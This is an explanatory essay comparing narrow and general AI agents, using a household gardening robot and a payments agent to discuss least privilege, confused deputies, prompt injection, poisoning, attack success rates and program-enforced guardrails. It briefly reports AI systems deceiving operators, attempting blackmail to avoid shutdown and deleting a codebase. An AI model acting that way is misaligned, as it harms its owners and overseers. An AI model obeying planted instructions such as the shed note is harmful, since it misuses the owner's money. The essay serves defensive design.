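# Task-specific and general-purpose AI systems: limiting what a deployed agent may know and do

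## What it means to limit an agent's knowledge, permissions and tasks

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, through software tools or a robot's body, without a person directing every step. There is no agreed definition beyond that. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions used by two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Under both definitions, agents can do damage because they act. One proposal for reducing that risk is to keep each agent narrow by giving it one job and only the knowledge and permissions that job requires.

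A household might have two agents. A robot tends the garden and has a camera, blades, a valve on the water supply and an account at an online seed shop. A payments agent handles the bills and has the login to the family's bank account. What would change if one machine did both jobs?

If a single agent replaced a household's garden robot and its payments agent, the machine that reads whatever text turns up in the garden, such as plant labels, seed catalogues or a note taped to the shed, could also empty the bank account. But it could also check whether the mortgage payment is due on Friday before ordering forty tulip bulbs. Some things might not change, because the robot and the payments agent may already run on the same trained model, rented from the same company. In that case, the only difference between them was the access the household gave each one.

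"Keep it narrow" can mean at least four things, and an agent limited in one of these ways can be unrestricted in the others.

### Four limits on a gardening robot

A limit on knowledge restricts what the model has learned. A model stores what it learns from its training data in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A gardening robot with a strict knowledge limit might have learned when to prune a rose and how much water a tomato needs, but nothing about bank transfers.

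Limiting what an agent may read while it works is different from limiting what its model knows. Either limit can fail without the other, though people tend to confuse them. The robot needs its camera, the weather forecast and its past seed orders, but not the family's email. A model can know a great deal about mortgages without ever receiving this family's mortgage statement. And a robot whose model learned nothing about banking can still photograph a bank letter left on the garden table and upload it with the picture of the aphids.

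The owner can also limit what the agent does, for example by letting the robot run its blades only inside the fence, open the valve for twenty minutes at a time, and spend up to thirty pounds a month at one shop. Limits on reading and acting both count as permissions if something outside the model enforces them. A monthly cap that the seed shop applies to the account is therefore a permission, but an instruction to the robot to spend sensibly is not, because nothing blocks a purchase if the model ignores it.

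The third limit is on the tasks that users may give the robot. A manufacturer could sell it with three buttons (mow, water, prune) or with a microphone that accepts any spoken request. A child could use the microphone to ask for help with homework, and the robot may be able to help without reading a forbidden file or using a forbidden tool. Conversely, a robot with a single button marked "keep the garden healthy" may need permission for many actions to do that one task.

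These four together make up the agent's scope: the tasks, knowledge, data and actions that it is meant to have, and no others.

A system that does few tasks can still be dangerous. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) scored several systems from 0 to 5 on generality and, separately, on what they call efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. ChatGPT-3.5, used only for chat, scored higher than a Waymo self-driving car on generality (level 3 against level 2) but much lower on efficacy (level 2 against level 4). The car does only one kind of task, but it can kill someone while doing it. A robot with blades is more like the car, and its blades stay just as sharp if its owner can ask it to do fewer things.

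### How an agent works

Developers can easily impose one of the four limits without the others because of how agents are built. An agent is built around a base model, today usually a large language model, which by itself only takes in text (and often images) and produces more text. The developer writes a fairly ordinary program around the model, often called a scaffold, which assembles the model's input. This input, called the context, consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, recent camera pictures, notes from earlier sessions, and a list of tools. Lassiter and Bent explain that a tool is a function the agent can call to pull information from an outside source or push information to it.

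Suppose the owner tells the robot to water the tomatoes. Roughly this happens:

1. The program adds the request to the context and runs the model on it.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a piece of text with the name of a tool (the valve) and its arguments (bed three, ten minutes).
3. The program reads the call and compares it with whatever limits the developer has built in. If the call passes, the program opens the valve.
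4. The program adds the result to the context ("valve open, flow normal") and runs the model again. The loop goes on until the model produces a closing message instead of another call.

The model can only produce a request to open the valve, and a different piece of software determines whether the valve opens. Permissions can therefore be enforced from outside the model. A check at step 3 works the same way however capable the model is, even if it has just made a serious mistake.

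Knowledge doesn't work like this. It sits in the parameters, and by the time the program assembles a context, training is over. A developer who wants the model to lack some piece of knowledge has to see to it during training, or alter the model afterwards. (Even then the knowledge can come back in through the data. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that an agent with access to outside repositories no longer depends on what it had at training time. A robot that learned nothing about banking, but can open any web page, can look banking up.)

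In this design, the base model can be broader than the product, and it usually is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The survey chose products that were popular and highly agentic, whether or not they were narrow, so it doesn't count how many single-purpose products run on a general model. But it does show that most companies that build agents use other companies' general-purpose models instead of training their own.

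A firm that wants to sell a pruning robot can start from a general-purpose model that already reads plant labels and can make sense of "not so short this time", and then write a page of instructions. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, grant that such general components let developers solve many more problems with little effort. But they think developers then have a poorer understanding of what their own systems can do, how to use them safely, and what new risks they bring. The pruning firm knows far less about the rest of what the model learned than about the instructions it wrote.

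The same base model can be used in very different agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that its profile may vary greatly with the environment and tools a developer gives it. For example, the same model could water a garden if given control of a water valve, or keep accounts if given a bank login.

### How general is a system?

Whether the pruning robot is a narrow or general system depends on what is counted, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider several candidates before choosing one.

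The European Union's AI Act treats a system as more general the more diverse its uses are. But "a use" has no fixed size, and it is hard to say where one task ends and the next begins. If a language model translates messages on a social media platform, its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next bit of text", and the system looks broader or narrower depending on the description. Generality could also be measured by revenue. According to a leaked document, OpenAI and Microsoft privately tied general intelligence to revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that by this test, BlackRock's trading software Aladdin should count as much more general than any language model, which is surely not the intended result.

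One proposed measure of a system's generality is "the number of tasks that external users can ask the system to perform". A system is general if that number is large, and specialised if it is small and the maker has specified the tasks well. The system's internal complexity doesn't matter, so a specialised system may have trillions of parameters, just as a company that sells a single product still needs accountants and a personnel department. Adding a microphone to a specialised robot with three buttons would make it general, because users could then ask for many more tasks, even though the model and the rest of the hardware are the same.

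El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a practical way to count a system's tasks, which is to look at the list of functions it offers to other software. They admit that this isn't fully rigorous, because an empty text box is one function but accepts any request in the language. The measure only works if one counts the tasks that the box can be used for.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure how widely an agent can operate effectively. They propose five levels, plus a null value for a system that can't perform any task.

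| Level | What the agent can do well | Examples they score |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
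| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

The two measures can give different results for the same robot. It is about as specialised as a product gets if judged by its three buttons, but it belongs at G.3 or above if judged by what its model could do with a different program around it. It helps to use separate terms for the two. Whether a system is task-specific or general-purpose depends on what outside users can ask of it. Its capability is what it can do, whether or not anyone allows it.

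Whether it matters more to limit the interface or the model depends on the risk. Giving customers a fixed set of buttons is a good way to stop them from putting an agent to silly or harmful uses. But buttons restrict only the people who use them. When text reaches the model by another route, the model's capability and the permissions it already has matter a great deal.

### Least privilege and two ways around it

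Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (original page reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 course slides, *Principles*). Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interfere with one another, and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

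Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is that a system should start by granting no access and add permissions case by case, instead of allowing everything and subtracting. They argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something it shouldn't and may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, the gardening robot's owner will find out the same day if it can't order seeds, but may not find out for years that it can read the bank statements.

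El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply the rule to AI. They argue that a model in use should typically get its input data and the computing hardware it needs, but no access to the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard. A gardening robot needs more access than this because it has to see the roses and buy seeds, but its web access can be limited to one shop.

Least privilege removes access that the agent doesn't need, but it doesn't prevent someone from misusing the access that the agent does need.

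One way to do that is prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This can work because the owner's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one stream of input, and the model has to distinguish the instructions from text that is only there to be read. Suppose that the seed shop's page for sweet peas includes a line telling any AI agent to add a garden gnome to the basket. If the agent follows that line and buys the gnome, it stays within its permissions, because it is using the right shop and the gnome costs less than the monthly cap.

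The gnome is harmless, but an attacker can use the same trick to do damage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a language model whose output is sent directly as email replies, which an attacker can exploit to spread a spam worm. The model needs no unusual privileges for this, only the ability to send replies that no later step checks.

The other way to get around least privilege, the confused deputy, is older than language models. A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the operators gave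 it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, so it let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

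Hardy considers the code that wrote the output correct when its programmers wrote it, and wrong only once the operators added the licence. He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to state which it was using for a given file. A narrower licence would have helped partly. If it had covered only the statistics file, the bills would have survived, but a user could still have wiped out the statistics file by typing its name.

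Hardy's remedy was to do away with names and licences in favour of an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user hands the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user who holds no ticket for the billing records has no way of pointing the compiler at them. (Security engineers call such a ticket a "capability", which has nothing to do with the sense the word has in AI.)

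In the garden example, the robot is a confused deputy when the girl next door asks it for sunflower seeds and it orders them on the family's account, which she has no access to. This isn't prompt injection, because nobody disguised anything. The gnome case involved both problems, because the author of the web page couldn't spend the family's money and used hidden instructions to get the robot to spend it.

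If the garden machine wrongly buys sunflower seeds and a gnome, the household loses at most thirty pounds a month. If one machine does both household jobs, the girl at the fence and whoever wrote the web page can address a system that holds the bank login. There are three main positions on how to handle this risk. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would build separate specialised systems, so that the garden machine only does gardening and its makers can specify precisely what it should do. Proponents of least privilege would keep the general model but restrict its permissions, so that software outside the model blocks the bank transfer whatever the model produces. Defenders of general-purpose systems accept the breadth because they expect it to bring competence and judgement, including the judgement not to buy the gnome.

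## The case for separate specialised systems

A household using separate systems would buy two machines from different makers, one for the garden and one for banking. The garden machine would prune, mow and water. Nobody could get it to make a bank transfer, because it holds no login and, in the strictest version, its model contains no information about bank transfers. Advocates expect several independent benefits. A narrow machine may lack the means for the worst behaviour, its maker can test it more thoroughly, attackers may find fewer openings, and someone who breaks into the garden machine still has no access to the bank account.

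Some narrow systems already work very well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and Waymo's software drives cars. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the large AI companies, contrasts both with generative AI in a New York Times passage that the blog post *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (2025) reproduces. He writes that the industry can't guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions, and mentions studies in which such systems deceived their operators or tried blackmail when something threatened their continued operation. AlphaFold and Waymo's cars "won't misbehave that way", he argues, because their operating parameters are much narrower.

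He is surely right about AlphaFold. It takes in a sequence of amino acids and returns a structure, so it has no way to threaten anyone. But AlphaFold also has no tools and never acts on its own, so comparing it with a general agent changes several things at once and can't show how much of the safety comes from narrowness. The Waymo car is a better example because it does act on its own and still can't blackmail its passenger. Neither example covers a pruning robot whose maker started from a general language model and added a page of instructions, because that robot could probably still write a competent blackmail letter.

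*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper, argues that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general, and that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way either. Protein models are an example. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026) observes in the journal *Dædalus* that the ones that work well are specialised, although he also mentions a hope that more generic models will come.

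An older objection to specialisation is that it makes people miserable. The sociologist Georges Friedmann described factory labour as "work in crumbs", and later research linked highly specialised jobs to boredom and disengagement. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this objection for human workers but reply that it doesn't apply to algorithms.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Marcus argues from what a narrow system can't do, whereas Aguirre (2025), a physicist, specifies the combination of abilities he fears. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that acts independently and outperforms people at nearly everything. He describes such a system by its autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how wide its scope is and how well it adapts) and intelligence (how competent it is at cognitive tasks). He thinks people can govern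 systems that lack at least one of these. A system that matched or exceeded the best humans in all three would have the combination that makes humans so effective. It could replace people wholesale, and he thinks they couldn't control it.

Aguirre would write this distinction into law. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm whether or not they had been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get safe harbours from that liability, which would give firms a financial reason to stay narrow. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the European Union's AI Act does nearly the reverse by restricting some specialised models more than models with general capabilities. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye.

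Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reproduce Aguirre's diagram in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They write that risks generally increase as a system gains intelligence, autonomy or generality. They call both AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower easy to control. AlphaFold has high intelligence in one domain but no autonomy or generality, and the lawn mower has high autonomy but no intelligence or generality. They judge that a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it would be so narrow, even though it would be highly autonomous and highly intelligent.

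Those expert judgements about examples seem reasonable, but no measurements support them. They also concern one particular danger, that people lose the ability to direct or stop a system. Households face a more ordinary risk, since even a mediocre agent with the bank login could empty the account after reading a web page that contains malicious instructions. The three-part analysis therefore gives a reason not to build one machine that does everything extremely well and without supervision, but it gives much less guidance on whether today's gardening robot should also pay the gas bill.

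It also leaves open which property to give up. Aguirre's preferred alternative, which he calls Tool AI, can include a general-purpose model as long as people keep guaranteed control over the whole system. A family could apply this by letting one general agent prepare every payment and having a parent approve each one, which reduces the agent's autonomy but not its generality.

Bengio and colleagues consider ways to limit each property. An agent with less autonomy would have fewer ways to affect the world directly. As an example of the harm agents can do, they mention one that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. To limit intelligence, developers would match the model to the difficulty of the job, since people often use AI for quite simple requests. To limit generality, they discuss suppressing a model's abilities in particular high-risk fields, but they don't recommend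 a separate machine for each job. They also warn that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". Advocates of specialised systems can therefore cite them for the premise that generality adds risk, but hardly for the conclusion that each job should have its own system.

### Many bounded services

A family may accept all this and still want help with many other jobs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a collection of AI systems can be general while each system in it stays bounded. He was responding to a then common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. He proposes thinking about services instead. Translation and image recognition are services, and so is developing new services. If the family wants to start bottling jam, a development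 service can build a machine for that without changing the gardening robot.

Drexler separates developing a system from using it. On his model, the maker of a gardening robot would gather experience from thousands of gardens, train a new version centrally, test it and send it out. The robot wouldn't retrain itself on the job, so the version in use would be the one the maker tested. Drexler considers this perhaps the most important advantage of the separation, because a stable product with a specific purpose is well suited to extensive testing before anyone uses it.

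For Drexler, a system with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It might translate better if it knew a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, and he sees no reason why that knowledge should make it pursue plans of its own. If developers reward both quality and efficiency, he expects the system to spend its computation only on the translation. On this view, a gardening robot could know all about banking and still be a safe specialised product. This argument rests on how optimisation ought to work, and Drexler doesn't claim that it removes every danger. He devotes a section to the "ample risks" of AI services, including that they could empower bad actors and make it easier to build the dangerous agents he wants to avoid.

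Drexler's expectations about incentives look weaker. He saw little reason to build self-transforming agents, since services could deliver the same value more easily. But Aguirre points out that several leading AI companies were founded to pursue artificial general intelligence, and nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on a few families of general-purpose models. Many of these products resemble Drexler's services from the outside, but their makers have mostly not built the focused components that other advocates of specialisation want.

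El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their argument for specialised components on ordinary software engineering. Engineers divide a complex system into modules and state what each module accepts, what it returns and what it must do. They can then test a module, or sometimes prove it correct, without thinking about the rest of the system. For example, the function SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint of any file. Because it does one fixed thing, researchers have studied it thoroughly for decades, and virtually all complex modern software now depends on it. Several makers can also build a module to the same description, so if one version fails, another can replace it.

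A watering module could take in soil moisture and a weather forecast and return the number of minutes to keep the valve open. Its maker could test it with a dry bed, a flooded one, a broken sensor and a frozen pipe. A maker who adds a microphone and an open-ended assistant has to guess what people will ask for.

The comparison with SHA-256 is a bit generous, though. People wrote that function line by line, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from data, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that learning systems are hard to specify precisely. A pruning module has to identify dead stems from photographs, and nobody can list every photograph it might be given. Narrowness still makes testing easier, because the maker knows what to test for, but it doesn't provide the kind of proof that engineers can sometimes give for conventional code.

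### Bounded AI

Drexler limits a system's task but is not much concerned about what it knows. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a proposal Mateusz wrote at the research organisation Convergence Analysis in early 2025, would limit capability as well. It would make a system strong in the abilities its job needs and weak in those that would make it dangerous when combined with them. Mateusz conjectures that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems capable enough to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence but too limited to cause a catastrophe.

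The makers of a bounded system need to know how large its effects can get, both inside and outside its domain, and how reliably people can interrupt them. For the gardening robot, the worst effect inside the domain might be a ruined hedge, and a stop button halts the blades. Outside the domain, the robot can spend up to thirty pounds a month, and the owner can cancel an order before it ships. The less certain the makers are about the size of the effects, the more reliably people must be able to interrupt them. Mateusz wants tighter bounds outside the domain, where the makers usually have less control.

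The proposal lists required and forbidden capabilities for several possible products. A laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It should be bad at modelling human psychology, so that it can't manipulate people, and lack the computer engineering skills to copy itself elsewhere. An AI that guides a surgical robot would need to plan operations within constraints that a human can understand, and it probably shouldn't have knowledge unrelated to medicine.

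These two lists are fairly easy to separate for the laboratory assistant, but not for an assistant that looks after someone's computer, which needs to be good with computers but must not have the skills to get around its safeguards. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that can do unacceptable damage. Gardening mostly isn't such a domain, but payments may well be, because an agent that can send money to the gas company can send it to a thief by the same steps. Limits on capability would then work best on a system like the gardening one, which the household has least reason to fear.

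Mateusz lists the existence of the Goldilocks Zone as an open question. The strongest evidence for it is AlphaFold, which is powerful, beneficial and narrow. The proposal also cites gaps in general models, such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses optimally. These gaps are weaker evidence, since newer models have replaced o1 and Mateusz expected that such gaps might not last. A maker can't rely on an unplanned gap as a safety limit, because it can disappear in the next version.

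### What separation is worth to the household

Even if neither machine is harder to break into than a general one, separation might still limit the damage. How much it helps depends on which machine attackers can reach and what that machine controls. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose an attacker who takes over the garden machine costs the family £1,000, and one who takes over the payments agent costs them £50,000. Each machine has a 2% chance of being taken over in any year. The expected yearly loss is 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 50,000 = £1,020. Now suppose one machine does both jobs and also has a 2% chance of being taken over. Its expected yearly loss is 0.02 × 51,000, which is also £1,020.

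In this case, separation leaves the average loss unchanged and affects only whether the losses happen together. If the two takeovers are independent, the chance of losing everything in the same year falls from 2% to 0.04%, but the chance of losing something rises from 2% to 3.96% because there are now two machines to attack. A family that could survive losing the garden but not losing everything might still prefer separate machines.

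That result assumes that the joint machine is no easier to break into than either separate one. This could be true if the danger came from a flaw that didn't depend on what the machine reads, but it is much less plausible for prompt injection, where every source of text is another way in. Anyone could leave a note on the shed for the garden machine to read, while the payments agent might read only bills from a few known companies. Suppose the yearly chance of a takeover is 5% through the garden machine's inputs and 0.5% through the payments agent's.

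A joint machine reads everything, so it can be taken over by either route. The chance that neither takeover happens is 0.95 × 0.995, which leaves a 0.05475 chance of at least one. With £51,000 at stake, the expected loss is about £2,792 a year. The separate machines have expected losses of 0.05 × £1,000 = £50 and 0.005 × £50,000 = £250, or £300 a year in total.

Nearly all of the £2,492 difference comes from one product. If *p* is the chance of a takeover through each set of inputs and *L* is the loss that each set of powers can cause, the saving from separation is

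*p*(garden) × *L*(money) + *p*(money) × *L*(garden) − *p*(garden) × *p*(money) × [*L*(garden) + *L*(money)].

The first term is 0.05 × 50,000 = £2,500, the second is £5, and the correction for years in which both attacks succeed is £12.75. The family is paying to keep the notes on the shed away from the bank login. Separating two machines that both read trustworthy text, or that both control very little, would save much less.

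Separation also helps with harms that require control of both jobs. A burglar might use the garden camera to see that the family is away and the payments agent to stop paying the alarm company. If this cost the family a further £100,000, then under the original 2% assumptions it would add £2,000 to the joint machine's expected loss but only £40 to the separate pair's.

| Invented assumptions | Expected yearly loss, one joint machine | Expected yearly loss, two separate machines |
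|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of takeover for any machine | £1,020 | £1,020 |
| 5% through garden inputs, 0.5% through payment inputs | £2,792 | £300 |
| 2% for any machine, plus a £100,000 harm that needs both powers | £3,020 | £1,060 |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a real example of the same concern, although it didn't involve AI agents. In 2023, foreign attackers broke into Microsoft's cloud infrastructure and the systems of several US institutions. The researchers argue that Microsoft's services are so closely connected that an attack could endanger even a customer who uses only some of them.

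The figures for the separate machines assume that breaking into one doesn't help with breaking into the other. Links between the two could make that false. Separation also doesn't protect against a forged gas bill, because the payments agent has to read bills, and that exposure accounts for £250 of the remaining £300. The calculation requires that whatever reads the notes on the shed can't reach the bank, but it doesn't require two different models.

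### Are general models easier to attack?

The calculation took the chance of a takeover as given. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this chance depends on the kind of model, because large models trained on very mixed data have more weaknesses for attackers to exploit. If they are right, this is a reason to build separate models and not just set separate permissions.

One argument for specialised systems concerns privacy. The leading way to stop a model from revealing its training data is differential privacy, in which developers add a little random noise to each model update to obscure the effect of any individual record. They have to add noise to every parameter, so protection gets harder as the number of parameters grows.

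Another part concerns poisoning, in which an attacker inserts harmful examples into the training data. The main defence is to discard examples that look unusual, but this works badly when there are many dimensions. Suppose clean examples vary independently by about one unit in each of *d* directions. A typical clean example lies about √*d* units from the average, which is 10 units if *d* is 100 and 1,000 units if *d* is a million. A filter based only on distance must accept such examples. It will therefore also accept a poisoned example that lies equally far from the average but in a single direction chosen by the attacker, where clean examples vary by only about one unit.

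El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that generality requires varied data, usually from large web crawls, and that malicious or private material is harder to spot in a varied collection. For example, a strange sentence is easier to notice in ten thousand pruning guides than in ten billion web pages. They also argue that a larger context window gives attackers more room for jailbreaking, or wording an input so that the model ignores its safety training.

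Much of this is well-founded theory, but it isn't a measurement of today's agents. The work cited for these effects dates from 2017 to 2024 and includes mathematical results, such as Kattis and Nikolov's lower bounds for differential privacy. The support cited for the point about mixed data is 2021 research on groups of computers that learn together when some may be malicious. Applying that research to one company filtering its own web crawl is a plausible inference, but it doesn't yield a figure like the 5% or 0.5% above.

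A system that counts as specialised by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition can still contain a very large model, and the theory about parameters applies to it too. One of their examples is the recommendation algorithm, which does a single job and which, they say, has given fake accounts enormous influence over what billions of people see. The security argument therefore favours small models with carefully chosen training data, and does not apply to a three-button robot that runs on a giant general model.

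More recently, Bengio and colleagues reported on a large competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 general AI systems in public use. They also reported that developers had made those safeguards much harder to break. Developers did this while the models were becoming more capable, which counts against any simple rule that bigger models must be less secure. Size may still reduce security, though, because the same safeguards might have worked even better on a smaller model.

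Bengio and colleagues add that models that process text, images, video and audio can have a very large attack surface, because an attack can come through any of these channels. This seems right, but it concerns the kinds of input a system accepts rather than the kinds of task it does, and even a robot that only gardens needs a camera.

None of this compares a small model trained on gardening with a general model under gardening instructions, in the same robot and against the same attackers. It isn't obvious which would do better. The small model would have fewer abilities for an attacker to exploit, but it might also be easier to fool with a forged plant label because it would never have learned what a forgery is.

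## The case for a general model with narrow permissions

The family could also use one general-purpose model for both the gardening robot and the payments agent, and still keep whatever reads the notes on the shed away from the bank. This would work whatever else the model can do, provided that a program outside it decides which of its tool calls go through.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes three kinds of defence against prompt injection. Developers can train the model to resist it, they can filter or rearrange the text the model reads, or they can enforce security outside the model by separating privileges and checking its use of tools. Proponents of narrow permissions prefer the third, mainly because the first two work only some of the time.

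Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls that a failing grade by the standards of web security. An attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

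Real attempts aren't independent, but repetition still helps attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5. Planted instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time when attackers had one attempt, 33.6% when they had ten and 63.0% when they had a hundred. Anthropic has released stronger models since, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that sufficiently strong attackers can defeat even the most robust models. An agent can also overstep without any attacker, by misreading what its user wants, so its owner can't rely on the model's restraint.

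### One tool call, step by step

The robot has a login at the seed shop. That gets it through the door, but as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. The owner therefore needs a policy, which might have four rules:

1. Allow a cut if the blades will stay inside the garden boundary.
2. Allow watering if the litres requested, plus the litres already used today, come to no more than 200.
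3. Allow an order if it goes to the seed shop and its price, plus this month's earlier spending, comes to no more than £30.
4. Refuse everything else.

Suppose the owner asks the robot to water the tomatoes, and the robot has already used 90 litres today. The request goes through five steps.

1. **Proposal.** The model produces a tool call to water bed three with 40 litres.
2. **Check against the policy.** The program looks for a rule about watering and finds rule 2. If it found none, it would refuse here.
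3. **Check of the arguments.** The program puts the actual numbers into the rule. 90 + 40 = 130, which is under 200.
4. **Execution or refusal.** The program opens the valve until the meter has counted 40 litres. Had the check failed, it would have left the valve shut and told the model why.
5. **Log.** The program records the proposal, the rule it applied and the result, in a file that the model can't edit.

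The second request is to tidy the apple tree. One branch hangs over the fence, and the model proposes a cut thirty centimetres into the neighbour's garden. Rule 1 covers cutting, but the location fails the test, so the program refuses and returns the reason. The model can then propose a cut on the family's side of the fence.

In the third request, a stranger has taped a note to the shed telling the robot to send £900 to a bank account. Suppose the model follows the note and proposes the transfer. No rule mentions bank transfers, so rule 4 applies. The program applies it without reading the note or needing to recognise it as an attack.

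Rules 2 and 3 depend on running totals, which the program has to keep itself. If it relied on the model for the robot's spending this month, anyone who fooled the model could also get past the check. For the same reason, the location in rule 1 should come from the robot's positioning system, not the model's description of where the branch is.

Security engineers call this kind of program a reference monitor. As Narisetty and colleagues explain, it must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. The first requirement is easy to fail in practice. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system, one version of which sits between an agent and its outside tools and requires no change to the agent. However, that version can't monitor tools that the maker built into the agent. The system's rules also need calls with clear names and arguments,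 so they don't work for an agent that pays bills by clicking around a bank's website. A rule can compare "pay the gas company £80" with a limit, but it is little use for "click here" without information about what is on the screen.

### Rules for airline, car and hospital agents

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, April 2026), a study at Carnegie Mellon University, provides the most direct evidence of how much checks like these can enforce of what an owner cares about, and whether they get in the way. It calls a limit enforced by ordinary program code a "symbolic guardrail". A "neural guardrail" instead uses another model to judge whether an action is acceptable. That model may catch many bad actions, but there is no guarantee that it will catch any particular one.

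They studied agents that, like the gardening robot, have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. They took the rules for an airline booking agent from τ²-Bench, a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, and the rules for a car's voice assistant from CAR-bench. A third benchmark, MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant that handles electronic medical records, had no safety rules, so they had language models write a set, partly through an automated version of a standard hazard analysis.

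They set aside sentences that gave background information or didn't concern the agent's behaviour, which left 126 requirements. They judged that code could enforce 93 of these, or 74%. The share was 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records, so the overall figure depends a good deal on which kinds of agent are included. Language models wrote the medical records policy, which had the lowest share.

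Most of the checks were simple. For example, before the airline agent cancels a ticket, the program can check that the ticket belongs to the customer making the request. It can also show the user a fixed confirmation request, instead of relying on the model to ask, or reject any output that isn't a properly formed tool call or a message to the user. Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed anything more elaborate, such as tracking where information had travelled or the order in which the agent used its tools.

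The requirements that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral with patients. Some prohibited the agent from making things up, and some required it to follow a certain order in a conversation. The rest depended on common sense. For instance, the airline agent must not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", which requires deciding what counts as asking.

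Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could replace this last rule with a cruder one that blocks compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule perfectly, but the rule would also turn away a customer who typed "I want my money back". The company has to decide whether guaranteed enforcement is worth the extra refusals.

The researchers then ran the agents both with a program's checks blocking violations and with the same checks only counting them. The models saw the full written rules in both cases. The simulated users were also language models.

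| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | The same, with checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o (50 tasks) | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 (50 tasks) | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 (100 tasks) | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 (300 tasks) | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
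| Medical records with hostile users, GPT-5 (50 tasks) | 62% | 0% | Not measured | Not measured |

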